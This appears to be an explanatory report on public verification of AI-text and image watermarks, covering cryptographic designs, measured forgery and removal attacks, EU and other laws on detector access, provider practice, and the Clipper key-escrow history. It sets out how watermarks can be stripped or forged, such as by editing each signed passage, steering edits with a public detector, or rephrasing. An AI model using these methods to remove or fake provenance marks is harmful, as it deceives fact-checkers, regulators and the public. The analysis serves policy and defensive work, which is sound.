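When the model has no real choice of words, the software can't always embed the required bit. Fairoze and colleagues add redundancy to the signature so that the checker can recover it even if some bits are wrong.

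Fairoze and colleagues prove that a forger cannot produce text that passes the watermark check without either breaking the underlying cryptography or copying a long run of words from the provider's real output. A forger can still add a false sentence before or after the copied words, so the check covers only those words.

The scheme is vulnerable to editing because it guarantees detection only if the signed opening passage and its signature survive in one unbroken run of words. If that run is 200 words long and an editor changes one word in 20 at random, the chance that it survives intact is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. The redundancy may repair a signature with a few damaged bits, but it can't repair a changed signed passage, because the hash no longer matches. A long answer can carry several signed passages, and detection needs only one intact passage with its signature. But someone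 can remove the watermark by changing one word in each signed passage, then use the public detector to check that it worked.

This could still be useful for text that people pass on unchanged, such as emails written by AI agents. It would do little about students or propagandists.

### Why signatures and robust marks don't fit together

A signature is valid only for the exact data signed, but a watermark has to survive when platforms compress an image or people crop it. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) tried to meet both requirements for images. Most of that team worked at Google DeepMind, which developed SynthID.

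They began with a version that isn't robust. A digital image stores each colour in each pixel as a number from 0 to 255. The software halves every number, rounds down and signs a hash of the result. It then stores the signature in the remainders that the rounding discarded. No number changes by more than 1, so the image looks the same, and anyone can check the signature. But ordinary compression alters the remainders and destroys the signature.

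To survive compression, the signature has to cover something that stays nearly the same when the image changes slightly. One scheme uses an embedding, a list of numbers that an AI model computes to summarise a picture, so that two versions of the same picture get similar lists. The provider signs the embedding, then hides both the embedding and the signature in the image with an ordinary robust watermark. A checker extracts them, verifies the signature, computes a new embedding from the image and accepts the image if the two embeddings are close.

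They proved that this design would be robust, unforgeable and publicly checkable if each part worked as it should, but current embeddings don't. An attacker can subtly alter one picture until its embedding is close to that of a completely different picture. The design accepts close matches so that the watermark survives compression. Someone could therefore take a signed embedding from a real AI-generated image, hide it in a photograph of a crime, and adjust the photograph until its embedding is close enough to the signed one to pass.

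Some evidence suggested that better models resist these attacks better, though the relationship was weak. The researchers hoped that future models would be good enough. AI has improved a great deal since February 2025, but Milis and colleagues still called cryptographic public detection impractical in October 2026. Text is even harder, because a sentence has much less room than a photograph to hide a signature.

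Even a perfect version would not have to resist deliberate removal, because the image study's definition of robustness covers only accidental damage, such as resizing.

### A public registry

*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid the problem by keeping the signature out of the text. The provider signs a 32-bit identifier and lists it in a public registry. The software expands the identifier into 96 targets, each a one or a zero computed from three of the 32 bits. Every candidate word counts as a one or a zero for one of the targets, and the software steers the model towards words that match. To check a text, anyone can take the majority value for each target and compare the results with the signed records.

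Editing spoils some of the votes, but the majority can still be right. The team tested 30 texts of about 2,000 tokens each. The detector recognised all 30 unedited texts, and at least 29 after each of eight kinds of damage, such as deleting a tenth of the tokens at random. With texts of 500 tokens, it recognised 24 after the same random deletion. The team did not test paraphrasing, the attack that defeats most text watermarks.

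The detector also accepted none of the 90 texts that it should have rejected, but this is little evidence of how often the design would produce false alarms. An unmarked text should agree with about half of the targets by chance, and the cut-off for agreement was also one half, so the detector would be expected to accept a good share of the unmarked texts. When the team lowered the cut-off to 0.3, the detector would be expected to accept nearly all of them, yet it still accepted none. Something other than the agreement score must have been rejecting these texts.

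More seriously, Fu and colleagues' prototype has only a placeholder for the component on which the whole idea depends. This component is meant to let the provider compute the votes with a secret and everyone else check them without it. It is also unclear whether any real component could prevent forgery, because a forger could run the public check on their own drafts. In the procedure the paper describes, the checker tests 192 possibilities for each word (96 targets, each a one or a zero). A forger could run the same tests on every candidate word and keep those that vote for an identifier already in the registry.

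Fu and colleagues accept that people could imitate the mark for a registered identifier if the votes are public. They claim only that nobody can create evidence for an identifier the provider hasn't signed. This does little to prevent forgery, since a forger can pick any valid identifier on the public list.

The check is also hard to use in practice because it depends on a "public context" that includes the user's prompt and the model's settings. The detector is meant to reject a text if the context is wrong, and a journalist who finds an anonymous post cannot know the prompt. The provider could publish every prompt in the registry, but few users would accept that.

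### Publishing one key of two

Milis and colleagues publish half of the watermark and use the other half to catch people who tamper with it, rather than trying to make forgery impossible.

Their design builds on the two-key watermark from their attack tests, in which the generator picks one of two keys at random for each token. The provider releases a detector for one key and keeps the other key private. In unedited text, each key is used for about half the choices, so the text should score about equally on both. An attacker who uses the public detector to guide edits will move the public score much more than the private one.

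The provider therefore runs two checks. It first combines the scores from both keys to decide whether the text carries the mark, then looks at the difference between the scores. It flags a forgery if the text appears marked but its public score is suspiciously high, and a removal if the text appears unmarked but its public score is suspiciously low.

To check for forgery, the software adds up the differences between each token's public and private scores. In an honest text, each difference is equally likely to favour either key. The software therefore flips the signs of the differences at random 50,000 times and counts how often the total is as lopsided as the real one. If this happens less than once in 1,000 times, it flags the text as a possible forgery. In a test on 5,992 genuine marked texts, it wrongly flagged 0.17%.

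The table shows how the checks work in a simplified scheme in which each key matches half of the words by chance. The text has 100 words, and the provider accepts one false alarm in 1,000 on each check. The text counts as marked if the two keys together have at least 123 matches. A marked text counts as forged if the public key has at least 23 more matches than the other key.

| Text | Public matches | Private matches | Total | Gap | Provider's verdict |
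|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 70 | 70 | 140 | 0 | Genuine mark |
| A person's writing | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | No mark |
| Forgery with too many edits | 85 | 50 | 135 | 35 | Forged |
| Forgery with too few edits | 68 | 50 | 118 | 18 | No mark |
| Well-judged forgery, lucky | 73 | 54 | 127 | 19 | Genuine mark |
| Well-judged forgery, unlucky | 73 | 47 | 120 | 26 | No mark |

The forger can't see the private matches, and their number falls above or below 50 by chance. If the forger stops at 73 public matches, the forgery passes both checks whenever the private count is 51 or more, which is 46% of the time. In this simplified scheme, no other stopping point gives the forger a better chance.

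### How well the split key held up

The experiments used the same model and 0.1% cut-off as the team's earlier attack tests. The attackers had full access to the public detector, including its score for every token. The table counts an attack as successful only if it gets past both of the provider's checks. Careless attackers ignore the balance check. Careful attackers stop a chosen distance past the public cut-off, and the table shows their best result over three distances.

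| Attack | No detector | Careless, with the public detector | Careful, with the public detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery by editing up to 20% of words | About 0.1% | 18.8% | 44.7% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | About 0.1% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| Removal by editing up to 20% of words | About 26% | 2.9% | 30.7% |
| Removal by rephrasing | About 81% | 63.4% | 98.7% |

The balance check works well against careless attackers. An attacker who uses the detector to remove a mark leaves the text so lopsided that they would do better without the detector. Forgery by word edits reached 18.8%, and the provider caught essentially every forgery when careless attackers replaced up to 40% of the words. A different way of steering the rephrasing did somewhat better than the one in the table, peaking at 23.1%.

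Careful attackers did much better, with a removal rate of 98.7%. But a blind attacker who changed the text slightly more reached 93.3%, so access to the detector added only a little. Milis and colleagues also found that blind rephrasing succeeded about 99% of the time when the attacker used a model from an unrelated family. A public detector can hardly make removal much easier than that.

The public detector raised the success rate of forgery from about one in 1,000 to almost one in two. This is close to the limit in the simplified scheme, but part of the agreement may be luck, because the real watermark uses more complicated scores than simple matches. A forger could improve the odds by writing several versions, but would need the private detector to know which would pass. If that detector were licensed to platforms, regulators and investigators, as Milis and colleagues suggest, anyone who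 gained access to one of those accounts could check the versions.

Milis and colleagues conclude that the liability from publishing half of the watermark is "real but bounded". Meta, where most of them work, would benefit from a cheap way to offer public checking. They published the 44.7% figure themselves, and it fits their conclusion if they mean the provider's liability. A provider accused over a forged text could show a little more than half the time that the text was forged or lacked the full mark. Without the private key, it could hardly ever do so.

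Outsiders can run only the public detector, and 99.9% of the forgeries in the same test passed it. A newsroom checking a leaked memo with a forged watermark would almost always get the wrong answer and would have to ask the provider for the right one. The split key therefore makes outsiders depend on the provider again, despite its conflict of interest, in the cases where someone has a motive to forge.

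The balance check also misses any tampering that affects both keys equally. For instance, inserting a person's name into a genuine marked text lowers both scores slightly and leaves the gap between them unchanged. When attackers replaced words blindly, the balance check flagged none of the texts. The team tried making the public key more sensitive to editing to catch such changes, but the combined check then lost more marked texts than the balance check recovered.

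Publishing only half of the mark also makes the public detector weaker. On unedited answers averaging about 360 tokens, the public detector caught 91.0%, while the provider's combined check caught 98.3%. On the first 100 tokens, which is longer than many social media posts, the public detector caught 24.6% and the combined check 57.7%.

Milis and colleagues say that a real deployment would probably return only a yes or no, which keeps forgery at chance level. That would be much safer, but the provider would have to run the detector on its own server, and users would again have to send in their texts. If people can download the public half and use it in private, forgers can read its scores for every word. A provider has to choose between these versions, and the reassuring results apply mostly to the server version, which is less public.

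The downloadable version still makes sense for low-stakes uses. Milis and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to know whether a personal AI agent wrote an email they received. Few people would bother to forge a watermark in such an email, and a wrong answer would do little harm. The downloadable version would be a poor basis for deciding whether a politician's leaked statement is real.

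### What providers use today

Of these designs, only the private detector on a provider's server is in use. Nothing suggests that any provider has adopted hidden signatures, zero-knowledge proofs, a registry or a split key, and Fu and colleagues' prototype isn't complete enough to deploy. Milis and colleagues note that most providers keep their text detectors secret.

Signed metadata is the one widely used method that anyone can check and nobody can forge without the signing key. Anthropic and OpenAI both attach it to images, and Anthropic offers a free tool for reading the metadata it attaches. But text loses the metadata when someone copies and pastes it.

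The split key would be the easiest of the public designs to adopt. Claude's text watermark is a version of Google's SynthID-Text, and Milis and colleagues showed that their method also works with it. Anthropic could in principle start generating text with two keys and publish one of them. This wouldn't work for text Claude has already written with a single key, because releasing that key would let anyone forge the mark.

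## Who can check watermarks under current law and company practice?

Most providers have kept their text detectors secret, but since August 2026 EU law has required the providers it covers to give people a way to check for their marks. Providers can still keep the keys secret. Anyone can now check an image for Google's or OpenAI's watermark. For text, the rules let providers limit the detector to approved experts, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both started by doing so.

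### The European duty and its two start dates

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to ensure that their systems' text, image, audio and video output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The European Commission (2026), the EU's executive, published guidelines on 20 July that treat marking and detection as separate duties, so a provider that embeds a watermark but gives nobody the means to detect it does not comply.

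Providers need not mark computer code, captions, or text that a tool has only checked for grammar. They also need not mark the output of systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. Police who lawfully generate a false identity for an undercover operation can therefore leave it unmarked. If it were marked, a suspect could check it with a public detector.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, points out that the later deadline covered most of the chatbots and image generators people used that summer.

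The extension ended as planned. On 2 December, iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that the marking duties had taken effect, together with a ban on intimate deepfakes. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark content as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No reports of fines or investigations appeared in the first few days.

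Older content will stay hard to check. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, providers need not mark output that was available before 2 August. A clip from early 2026 may therefore be synthetic even if a detector finds no mark.

### Who gets access under the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Six independent experts, including Bontcheva and Bechmann, led the drafting. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July.

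The European Commission (2026) lists 103 organisations that had signed the part for providers by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek and xAI are not on the list. Companies that don't sign still have the same legal duty, but they must prove in another way that they comply, and regulators will probably ask them more questions.

The Code's basic rule is that a detector should be available to the same people as the content. If the public may see a system's output, the provider must give the public free access to a detector with a suitable interface. If a system produces documents only for a company's own staff, and safeguards keep those documents inside the company, the provider can limit the detector to those staff.

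The Code makes an exception for free-form text, meaning text that people can copy without a file around it. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that watermarks in such text are less reliable and that the results may mislead people, so providers may restrict the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need. The restriction must end once better methods become standard, but the Code sets no date.

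The experts include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations. A provider must always give them free access to its detectors, with no limit on requests. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge other people who make very heavy use of a detector that is expensive to run.

Police therefore get the same access as a fact-checker. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the AI Act, can get more. If they make a reasoned request, a provider must give them its compliance documents and access to its marking and detection systems. The authorities must keep trade secrets confidential.

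Market surveillance authorities may also receive detectors from providers. A provider can retire a detector only if it offers a replacement that works at least as well and still recognises older marks. If it goes out of business or stops without a replacement, it must make its detector available to the authorities so that they can still check its old content. With most current watermarks, this would also let them forge the provider's mark.

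The rule on older marks makes sense when a provider upgrades its watermark, but after a key leaks, it would oblige the provider to keep recognising a mark that anyone can forge. The Code would be better if it required a warning in such cases.

Forensic detectors are optional. When the Code came out, its drafters did not think these detectors were mature enough to meet the AI Act's standards. Consistent with this, published detectors have done poorly on videos from recent generators. A provider can add a forensic detector to catch content that has lost its marks, and can share the results only with verified experts.

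### How much the rules expose

A provider can offer its detector as a public specification, downloadable software, or an online service. All three are safe for signed metadata, but for most current watermarks only the online service keeps the key secret.

The Commission hopes that detection will eventually not depend on online services. Its guidelines allow providers to use their own detectors only until common standards emerge for detectors that are secure, protect privacy and can run on a user's own device. No existing text watermark comes close to supporting such detectors without making forgery much easier. Under the guidelines, providers need not use technology that doesn't exist yet, so the Commission's hope creates no immediate duty to publish keys.

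Bontcheva and colleagues want detectors to withstand attack as well as ordinary editing. They list paraphrasing and repeated translation among the changes that marks should survive, as far as is technically feasible. That qualification matters a great deal because simple rephrasing defeats most text watermarks. They also encourage providers to limit how often people can query a detector, and require good cybersecurity where uncontrolled access could weaken the watermark.

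However, the verified experts must have unlimited requests, so an attacker who stole a newsroom's password would have one of the few accounts that a provider can't limit with an ordinary quota. The provider could still suspend an account with unusual activity, because the Code lets it keep minimal traffic records to prevent abuse.

A stolen account would help a forger much more if the detector returned scores instead of just a verdict. The Code lets providers report what proportion of a text their system wrote and which parts, and suggests limiting this detail to some users to avoid confusing the public. Forgery is a stronger reason to limit it, and even experts should probably get only a verdict unless they need more.

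The privacy rules partly address the objection that users must give their text to an AI company. Providers must delete submitted content immediately after the check and can't use it for other purposes, apart from narrow exceptions such as security. The Code also encourages them to accept a processed version of the content that doesn't reveal its meaning. But users, such as a journalist checking a leaked document, still have to trust the provider to follow these rules.

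Users can request a digitally signed copy of the result, which identifies the detector and includes the time of the check and a cryptographic fingerprint of the content. A newspaper could use this copy to show that a provider gave the result the newspaper printed.

### Finding the right detector

Someone who finds a suspicious paragraph online usually doesn't know which company's model might have written it. OpenAI warns developers that its checker doesn't detect content from other companies' models, so a negative result doesn't rule out those models. A careful fact-checker would have to try each provider's checker in turn.

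Checking a text with several providers' detectors also increases false alarms. If ten providers each run a detector with a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag a human-written text 9.6% of the time. At 0.1% each, the chance would be 1%. Regulators therefore need to consider the combined error rate, not only the rate of each detector.

The Code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can do this by adopting a common method for sending a query to the right detectors, putting a publicly readable signpost in the content to show which detector to use, or building a shared detector that other signatories can join.

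A signpost would reduce false alarms, because the checker would consult one detector instead of ten. But if anyone can read a signpost, someone may learn to remove or copy it. Removing it would leave the watermark in place but make it harder to find, and copying it would send people to the wrong detector. A shared detector would avoid these problems, but it would be a more valuable target for thieves, and smaller companies would depend on whoever runs it.

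### California, China and India

California's AI Transparency Act gives ordinary people a similar right, but not for text, which raises the hardest question in Europe. The act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free public tool that checks whether an image, video or audio clip came from their system. Providers may limit access to deal with a demonstrable security risk. Legislators postponed the start to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's duty began.

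The act gives state officials no detector of their own and no special access. They can use the public tool, and they can sue a provider that breaks the rules. The penalty is $5,000 per violation for each day the violation continues. From 2027, large online platforms will also have to look for standard provenance data in the content people post and show users what they find.

China makes platforms responsible for checking. Its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and hidden labels in file metadata. The hidden label identifies the provider and gives the content a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms have to read the metadata and tell users whether a post is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated.

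Chinese law gives users no right to a detector, and it gives the state more information than California law does. Providers must submit material about their labelling when they register an algorithm or undergo a security assessment. If a user asks for content without a visible label, the provider can supply it but must keep records for at least six months. An investigator could use those records to trace the content even if a public check found nothing.

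In February 2026, India's government issued rules that cover synthetic audio, images and video, but not text. Companies that offer tools for making such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social media platforms must ask users to declare synthetic content and must use technical means to check the declarations. The rules don't guarantee the public or the state access to a detector.

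| | Must providers offer a detector? | Is text covered? | Do platforms have to check? | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, free | Yes, but providers may limit detection to experts | No | Unlimited checks, access to provider systems on request, and abandoned detectors |
| California | Yes, free, from large providers | No | Large platforms, from 2027 | The public tool |
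| China | No | Yes | Yes | Material about providers' labelling |
| India | No | No | Large social media platforms | No detector |

When platforms check content, readers don't have to look for a detector. But the Chinese and Indian approaches rely heavily on metadata, which anyone can strip from a file before posting it. A public detector for a robust watermark can still identify such a file, but only if someone thinks to check it.

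### What the companies offer

Anthropic's public checker reads the signed metadata that Claude attaches to image files. It cannot check text. *Check if a file was made with Claude* explains that the tool runs in the user's browser, so the file never leaves the device. The Commission wants this kind of private, local checking for every mark.

Organisations that want to check text have to apply. Anthropic offers its detector to the groups listed in the Code, and to businesses that need to check Claude's output to meet their duties under the act. It plans to widen access over time. Anthropic marks text from supported models worldwide, but the Code provides for access to a detector only within the EU, so a fact-checker in Nairobi may read marked text without any right to check it.

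Anthropic also warns that a mark doesn't prove authorship. If a person writes an essay in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the translation can carry the mark even though the ideas are the person's own. In early November, as the December date approached, the company listed only one of three kinds of marking for four older models and was working to add the others.

Google's SynthID has become the closest thing to a common watermark. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners, and Anthropic uses a version of it for text. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by May, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and was extending its checks to Search and Chrome. Apple has adopted the watermark without signing the Code.

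Google offers two levels of access. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, describes a dashboard for early testers and journalists who verify content. Everyone else can upload an image or video to the Gemini app and ask whether AI made it. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini looks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning."

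Combining a watermark check with a chatbot's judgement is risky because Google can calculate the error rate of the first but not the second. Gemini was one of the chatbots that repeated the false accusation against James Talarico. The Code requires detection results to indicate, as far as technically feasible, whether they rest on metadata, a watermark or forensic analysis, a distinction that is especially important for Gemini users.

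OpenAI lets developers build its public check for images and audio into their own products, but it was slower to mark text. On 5 October 2026, it announced text watermarking for the EU in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which called the technology early, with "significant limitations". *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the system is called textGrain. It applies to eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and business customers who build on OpenAI's models can choose it anywhere in the world.

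OpenAI planned to open the text detector to researchers first. To meet its commitments under the Code, it must also give access to regulators, police, fact-checkers and others.

The detector's performance helps to explain the caution. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. If a fact-checker submitted 1,000 passages of that length, 100 of them watermarked text from ChatGPT, the detector would correctly flag about 80 and wrongly flag about nine, so about 90% of its flags would be right. If people had changed a quarter of the words in the watermarked passages, it would correctly flag 17 and still wrongly flag about nine, so only about 65% of its flags would be right.

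### Does an expert-only text detector inform the public?

Article 50(5) of the AI Act requires that people receive clear information by the time they first encounter the content. Ball argues that providers are meeting this requirement only "on paper", through detectors that most people cannot access. She coins the term "Machine-Only Transparency" for marks that software can read but people viewing the content cannot. Her example is someone who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark.

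People can upload a suspicious image to a public checker, though few will make the effort. But the recipient of a suspicious letter cannot check it this way if the provider reserves its text detector for experts.

The Commission's guidelines make the restriction hard to defend. They interpret "first exposure" as the moment when a person opens the detector to verify the content. This is generous to providers, because most people would say they were exposed to a post when they read it. But it assumes that the person has access to the detector. Someone who wants to check a text and is not allowed to will never get the information the law is meant to provide.

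The guidelines also include everyone likely to see the content among the people the rule should benefit. In May, a study from the European Commission (2026) went further and treated accessibility, meaning how easily people can check a mark and interpret the answer correctly, as one of five requirements in Article 50. Yet the Commission approved the Code, which lets providers deny the public access to text detectors.

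Providers can reply that a misleading detector doesn't inform anyone. If a university ran 10,000 essays written without AI through a detector with a 1% false positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 100 of them. Even a correct flag could lead to an unfair accusation, as with the translated Polish essay. Experts are more likely to know these limits, and a fact-checker can publish a verdict with suitable warnings.

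The AI Act also provides for visible labels, so the public doesn't depend entirely on watermarks. Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, generally have to disclose that they used AI. But propagandists will ignore the rule, and fact-checkers don't have time to check a suspicious letter sent to one pensioner.

Restricting public access to watermark detectors also doesn't stop people from testing text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the publishing platform Substack has built in detection tools from Pangram, which sells forensic detectors. Someone who can't use a provider's watermark detector may well turn to such a tool, so the restriction could leave the public with the less dependable method.

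Security is a weak reason for the restriction, because a detector that returns only a verdict gives attackers little help. Bontcheva and colleagues justify it by the risk of misleading results, so a provider that solved that problem would have little reason left to exclude the public.

Providers could lose the argument in court. The AI Act requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". That phrase concerns how well the technology works, and whether it also lets providers choose who may use the technology is less clear. Bontcheva and colleagues themselves state that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. But the Commission's guidelines let providers rely on an approved code, and a regulator is unlikely to punish a company for following it.

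The greater danger is that the temporary restriction becomes permanent. It ends only when more reliable and robust text detectors become the state of the art, and there are good theoretical reasons to think that no text watermark will ever withstand a determined effort to remove it. A company could truthfully say for decades that robust detection had not arrived. The Commission's AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so it has a chance to set a firmer condition by June 2028.

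A better condition would limit false alarms, which cause most of the harm when the public uses a detector and which providers can reduce even if marks remain easy to remove. The Code already requires providers to measure how accuracy changes with text length. A provider could open its detector to everyone for passages long enough to keep false alarms to, say, one in 100,000, and return no result for anything shorter. The public would miss many marked texts, especially edited ones, but could trust positive results much more.

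## Who should hold the watermark verification keys?

Even if the public can query a detector, someone has to hold its key, and with most current watermarks, whoever holds the key can also forge the mark. The provider always has a copy because its system needs the key to embed the mark. A government that wanted its own copy would be asking for key escrow, in which someone deposits secret keys with a third party so that the authorities can use them under set conditions. The United States tried key escrow for encryption in the 1990s and gave up within a decade.

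### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into a phone and encrypted calls. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded AT&T to build it around an NSA chip instead. The government announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993. Manufacturers could freely export products that contained it, whereas other strong encryption fell under the same export controls as rocket launchers. In return, the government would keep a copy of every chip's key.

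*Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, described the key escrow system in 1994. Neither writer was neutral, since Denning, a computer scientist, had reviewed the system for the government and Smid ran the escrow programme at NIST.

Each chip contained a serial number, a unique device key and a family key shared by all the chips. At the start of an encrypted call, the two phones agreed on a session key for that call. Each chip then encrypted the session key with its device key, added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, and encrypted the whole package with the family key. (A checksum is a short number calculated from other data that lets the receiver detect errors in them.) The chip sent this package, the Law Enforcement Access Field, ahead of the conversation. The chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it received a valid one.

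Police with wiretap authority would record the access field along with the call. A special computer used the family key to remove the outer layer and displayed the serial number. The police sent this number to two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury, and certified which agency was investigating, under what legal authority and for how long. A government lawyer had to confirm that the wiretap was lawful. Each agent held half of the device key on floppy disks. Officers from both agents carried the halves to the police, whose computer combined them into the device key and used it to unlock the session key.

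The agents kept their disks in safes that no officer could open alone, and they logged every request. When technicians programmed new chips, an officer from each agent had to be present, and if one left the room, everyone left. But a device key unlocked every call its chip encrypted, including calls the wiretap order didn't cover. The police were supposed to erase the key when the wiretap ended and send the agents confirmation.

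In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that a sender could use the NSA's strong cipher while giving the police a useless access field. The NSA had given him a card containing a more advanced version of the chip and agreed that he could publish his results. The receiving chip could test an access field only by its checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one made-up field in 65,536 would pass, and a sender could test made-up fields on the chip until one worked. Denning and Smid put the average search at 42 minutes.

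In its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, NIST replied that the flaw exposed nobody's conversations and that the delay made exploiting it impractical for phone calls. Anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would probably choose an easier method, such as a device without escrow. Denning and Smid added that later cards would be able to count invalid fields and lock up after too many. On a two-way call, the trick would also have to work at both ends, because both access fields contained the same session key.

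These replies were fair, but the existence of easier ways was an argument against the whole scheme. Criminals had no reason to buy a phone that the government had announced it could tap. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without his discovery. The growing store of keys was an obvious target for spies, and Clipper needed a special chip just as software was making encryption almost free. Only AT&T built a full product around it, which sold for more than $1,000. By 2000 the government had abandoned key escrow and relaxed its export controls.

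### How to split a key

Clipper's designers split each device key so that neither agent could use it alone. If the key is 1011, one agent gets 0110, which a computer picked at random, and the other gets 1101. Combining the two numbers restores the key, with a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 wherever they match.

| | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's half | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
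| Second agent's half | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A thief who steals 0110 learns nothing about the key. If the other half were 0000, the key would be 0110, and if it were 1111, the key would be 1001. Each of the 16 possible halves gives a different key, so the thief still has all 16 keys to try. Cutting the key down the middle would be much weaker, because a thief who stole the first two digits would have only four keys left to try. Cutting Clipper's 80-digit keys this way would have left about a trillion keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. The method Clipper used left more than a trillion times as many.

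The drawback is that losing either half destroys the key. Clipper's agents made four copies of each half and stored them at two sites. Another solution is to split the key into three pieces and give each of three holders a different pair. Any two holders then have all three pieces, while one holder alone is missing a piece and learns nothing about the key.

Splitting a key protects it from a thief or a corrupt officer, but not from someone who can give orders to all the holders. Clipper's two agents both belonged to the executive branch, which also ran the federal wiretaps. Police also had to combine the halves in one computer, which then held the whole key.

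### The case against escrow, and the reply

Abelson, Anderson, Blaze and eight other cryptographers and security specialists argued against escrow on technical grounds in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). They argued that any store of keys would attract thieves and tempt the people running it, and that splitting the keys would reduce these risks but at least double the cost of holding them. Escrowed keys would also have to be kept for years, whereas a phone without escrow can delete its session key after each call, so that nobody can decrypt a recording later.

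They also worried about scale. The United States had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies, and an escrow agent would have to check that each request came from a real officer with a real court order. The government wanted answers within two hours, at any time of day. Anyone who stole an officer's electronic credentials could use them to request other people's keys.

For watermarks, the group's most useful argument concerns signature keys, which people use to sign documents and prove who they are. The group saw no reason to escrow these keys, since someone who loses one can get a new one. Anyone who obtained a copy could also impersonate the owner.

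After American and British leaders called for access to encrypted messages, all eleven members of the group returned to the subject with four others in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015). They argued that the demand for quick access would prevent the usual precautions for very valuable keys, such as splitting them or keeping them offline. They cited the theft of sensitive data from the US Office of Personnel Management, which many other agencies relied on. They also asked which governments would qualify. If Britain could demand access, China would too, and a company with customers in both countries would have to decide whose police to trust.

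James Comey, then director of the FBI, responded to such concerns by saying that he wanted a "front door" with court orders and clear rules, and that building access in from the start was safer than improvising it later. The British government makes a similar case today. It says that a judge can authorise police to enter a criminal's home or open a parcel, and that the online world should be no different.

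In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, Levy and Robinson (2018), two technical officials at GCHQ, complained that the debate lacked details. Their proposal would have avoided a store of keys, the target that worried the cryptographers. Privacy International's *Ghosts in Your Machine* (2019) describes how a messaging service would instead silently add a police officer to a group chat. The service would have to deceive its users about who was listening.

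Officials have also exaggerated the danger of encryption. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps might be intelligible, which didn't happen. In 2011 Blaze noted that of the 3,194 wiretaps in the latest federal report, six had encountered encryption and none had failed because of it. Those figures are weaker evidence now, because many popular messaging apps have since made strong encryption the default.

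The dispute continues in Britain. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys for iCloud accounts on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if a court orders it to. In February 2025, Apple withdrew the feature for British users after the government secretly ordered it to keep the ability to read their accounts. In August, the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders* reports that the Home Office then issued a new order covering only British users, and that Apple challenged it in July 2026.

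For almost two years, British ministers would neither confirm nor deny that they had served Apple with a secret encryption order. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed the order on 19 November 2026, finding that doing so would tell adversaries nothing they couldn't learn elsewhere, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The tribunal will consider whether the order is lawful in 2027. Its judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) quotes a letter in which two members of Congress complained that Britain had let Apple brief the US Vice President and Attorney General but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

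### Does the comparison with encryption hold?

A leaked encryption key permanently exposes private messages, while a leaked watermark key normally exposes nothing private. However, a thief with the watermark key can put the provider's mark on genuine content, and can more easily remove the mark from a text while leaving the text almost unchanged. In 1997, Abelson and colleagues considered forgery the smaller harm. They noted that if a body that certifies people's signature keys lost its own secret, the only direct damage would be forged certificates, whereas an escrow agent's loss could expose every user's secrets. This comparison is less reassuring for watermarks, because a watermark is useful only if people can trust it.

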